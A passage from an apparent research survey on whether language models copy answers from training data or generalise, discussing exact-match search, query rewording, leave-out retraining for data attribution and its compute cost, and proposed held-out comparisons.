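The simplest check is to search the training data for the query. An exact match means the query was seen, but the model may still have been able to work out the answer without having seen it. If there is no exact match, near-copies are worth looking for, since Liu and colleagues found that models could complete passages even after every exact copy was removed from the training data. Searching only a sample of the data can't rule out a match in the rest.

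Rewording the query tests how much the answer depends on particular words. If the model answers correctly in one wording but not in others, it may have memorised a sentence rather than the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues guard against this by requiring correct answers to three wordings. Changing the content, as Ruis and colleagues did with the numbers, is a better test of whether the model uses a general method. If the same documents remain influential, they can't all be sources of a copied answer. A change in the ranking is harder to interpret, because influence can depend on word order even when the meaning stays the same.

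Retraining without the matching text is the most direct test of whether the model depended on it. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* applies this test to text that a model generated. Removing the training examples its method ranked highest raised the loss on that text more than removing those chosen by BM25, Gecko or TrackStar. The test takes a lot of compute, though. Dai and colleagues used about 5,700 GPU-hours to train 270 models with about 67 million parameters each.

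Even retraining doesn't show on its own whether a model copied or generalised. Sindlinger and colleagues' model, when trained without sentences containing reflexives, did no better than chance on reflexives. The original model had needed those sentences, but it could have used them to learn a rule that it then applied to test sentences it had never seen. To call an answer copied, a researcher would have to show both that the removed text contained the answer and that the model couldn't produce it from the remaining text.

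A more direct experiment would compare influence on texts a model trained on with influence on similar texts it didn't train on. Sindlinger and colleagues' mixed corpus could support this comparison, because they removed repeated sentences and held out 10% of the rest for future work on unseen data. With single-pass training, one could also measure the influence of earlier documents on one text just before and just after the model trains on it, which would keep the query's wording and difficulty the same.
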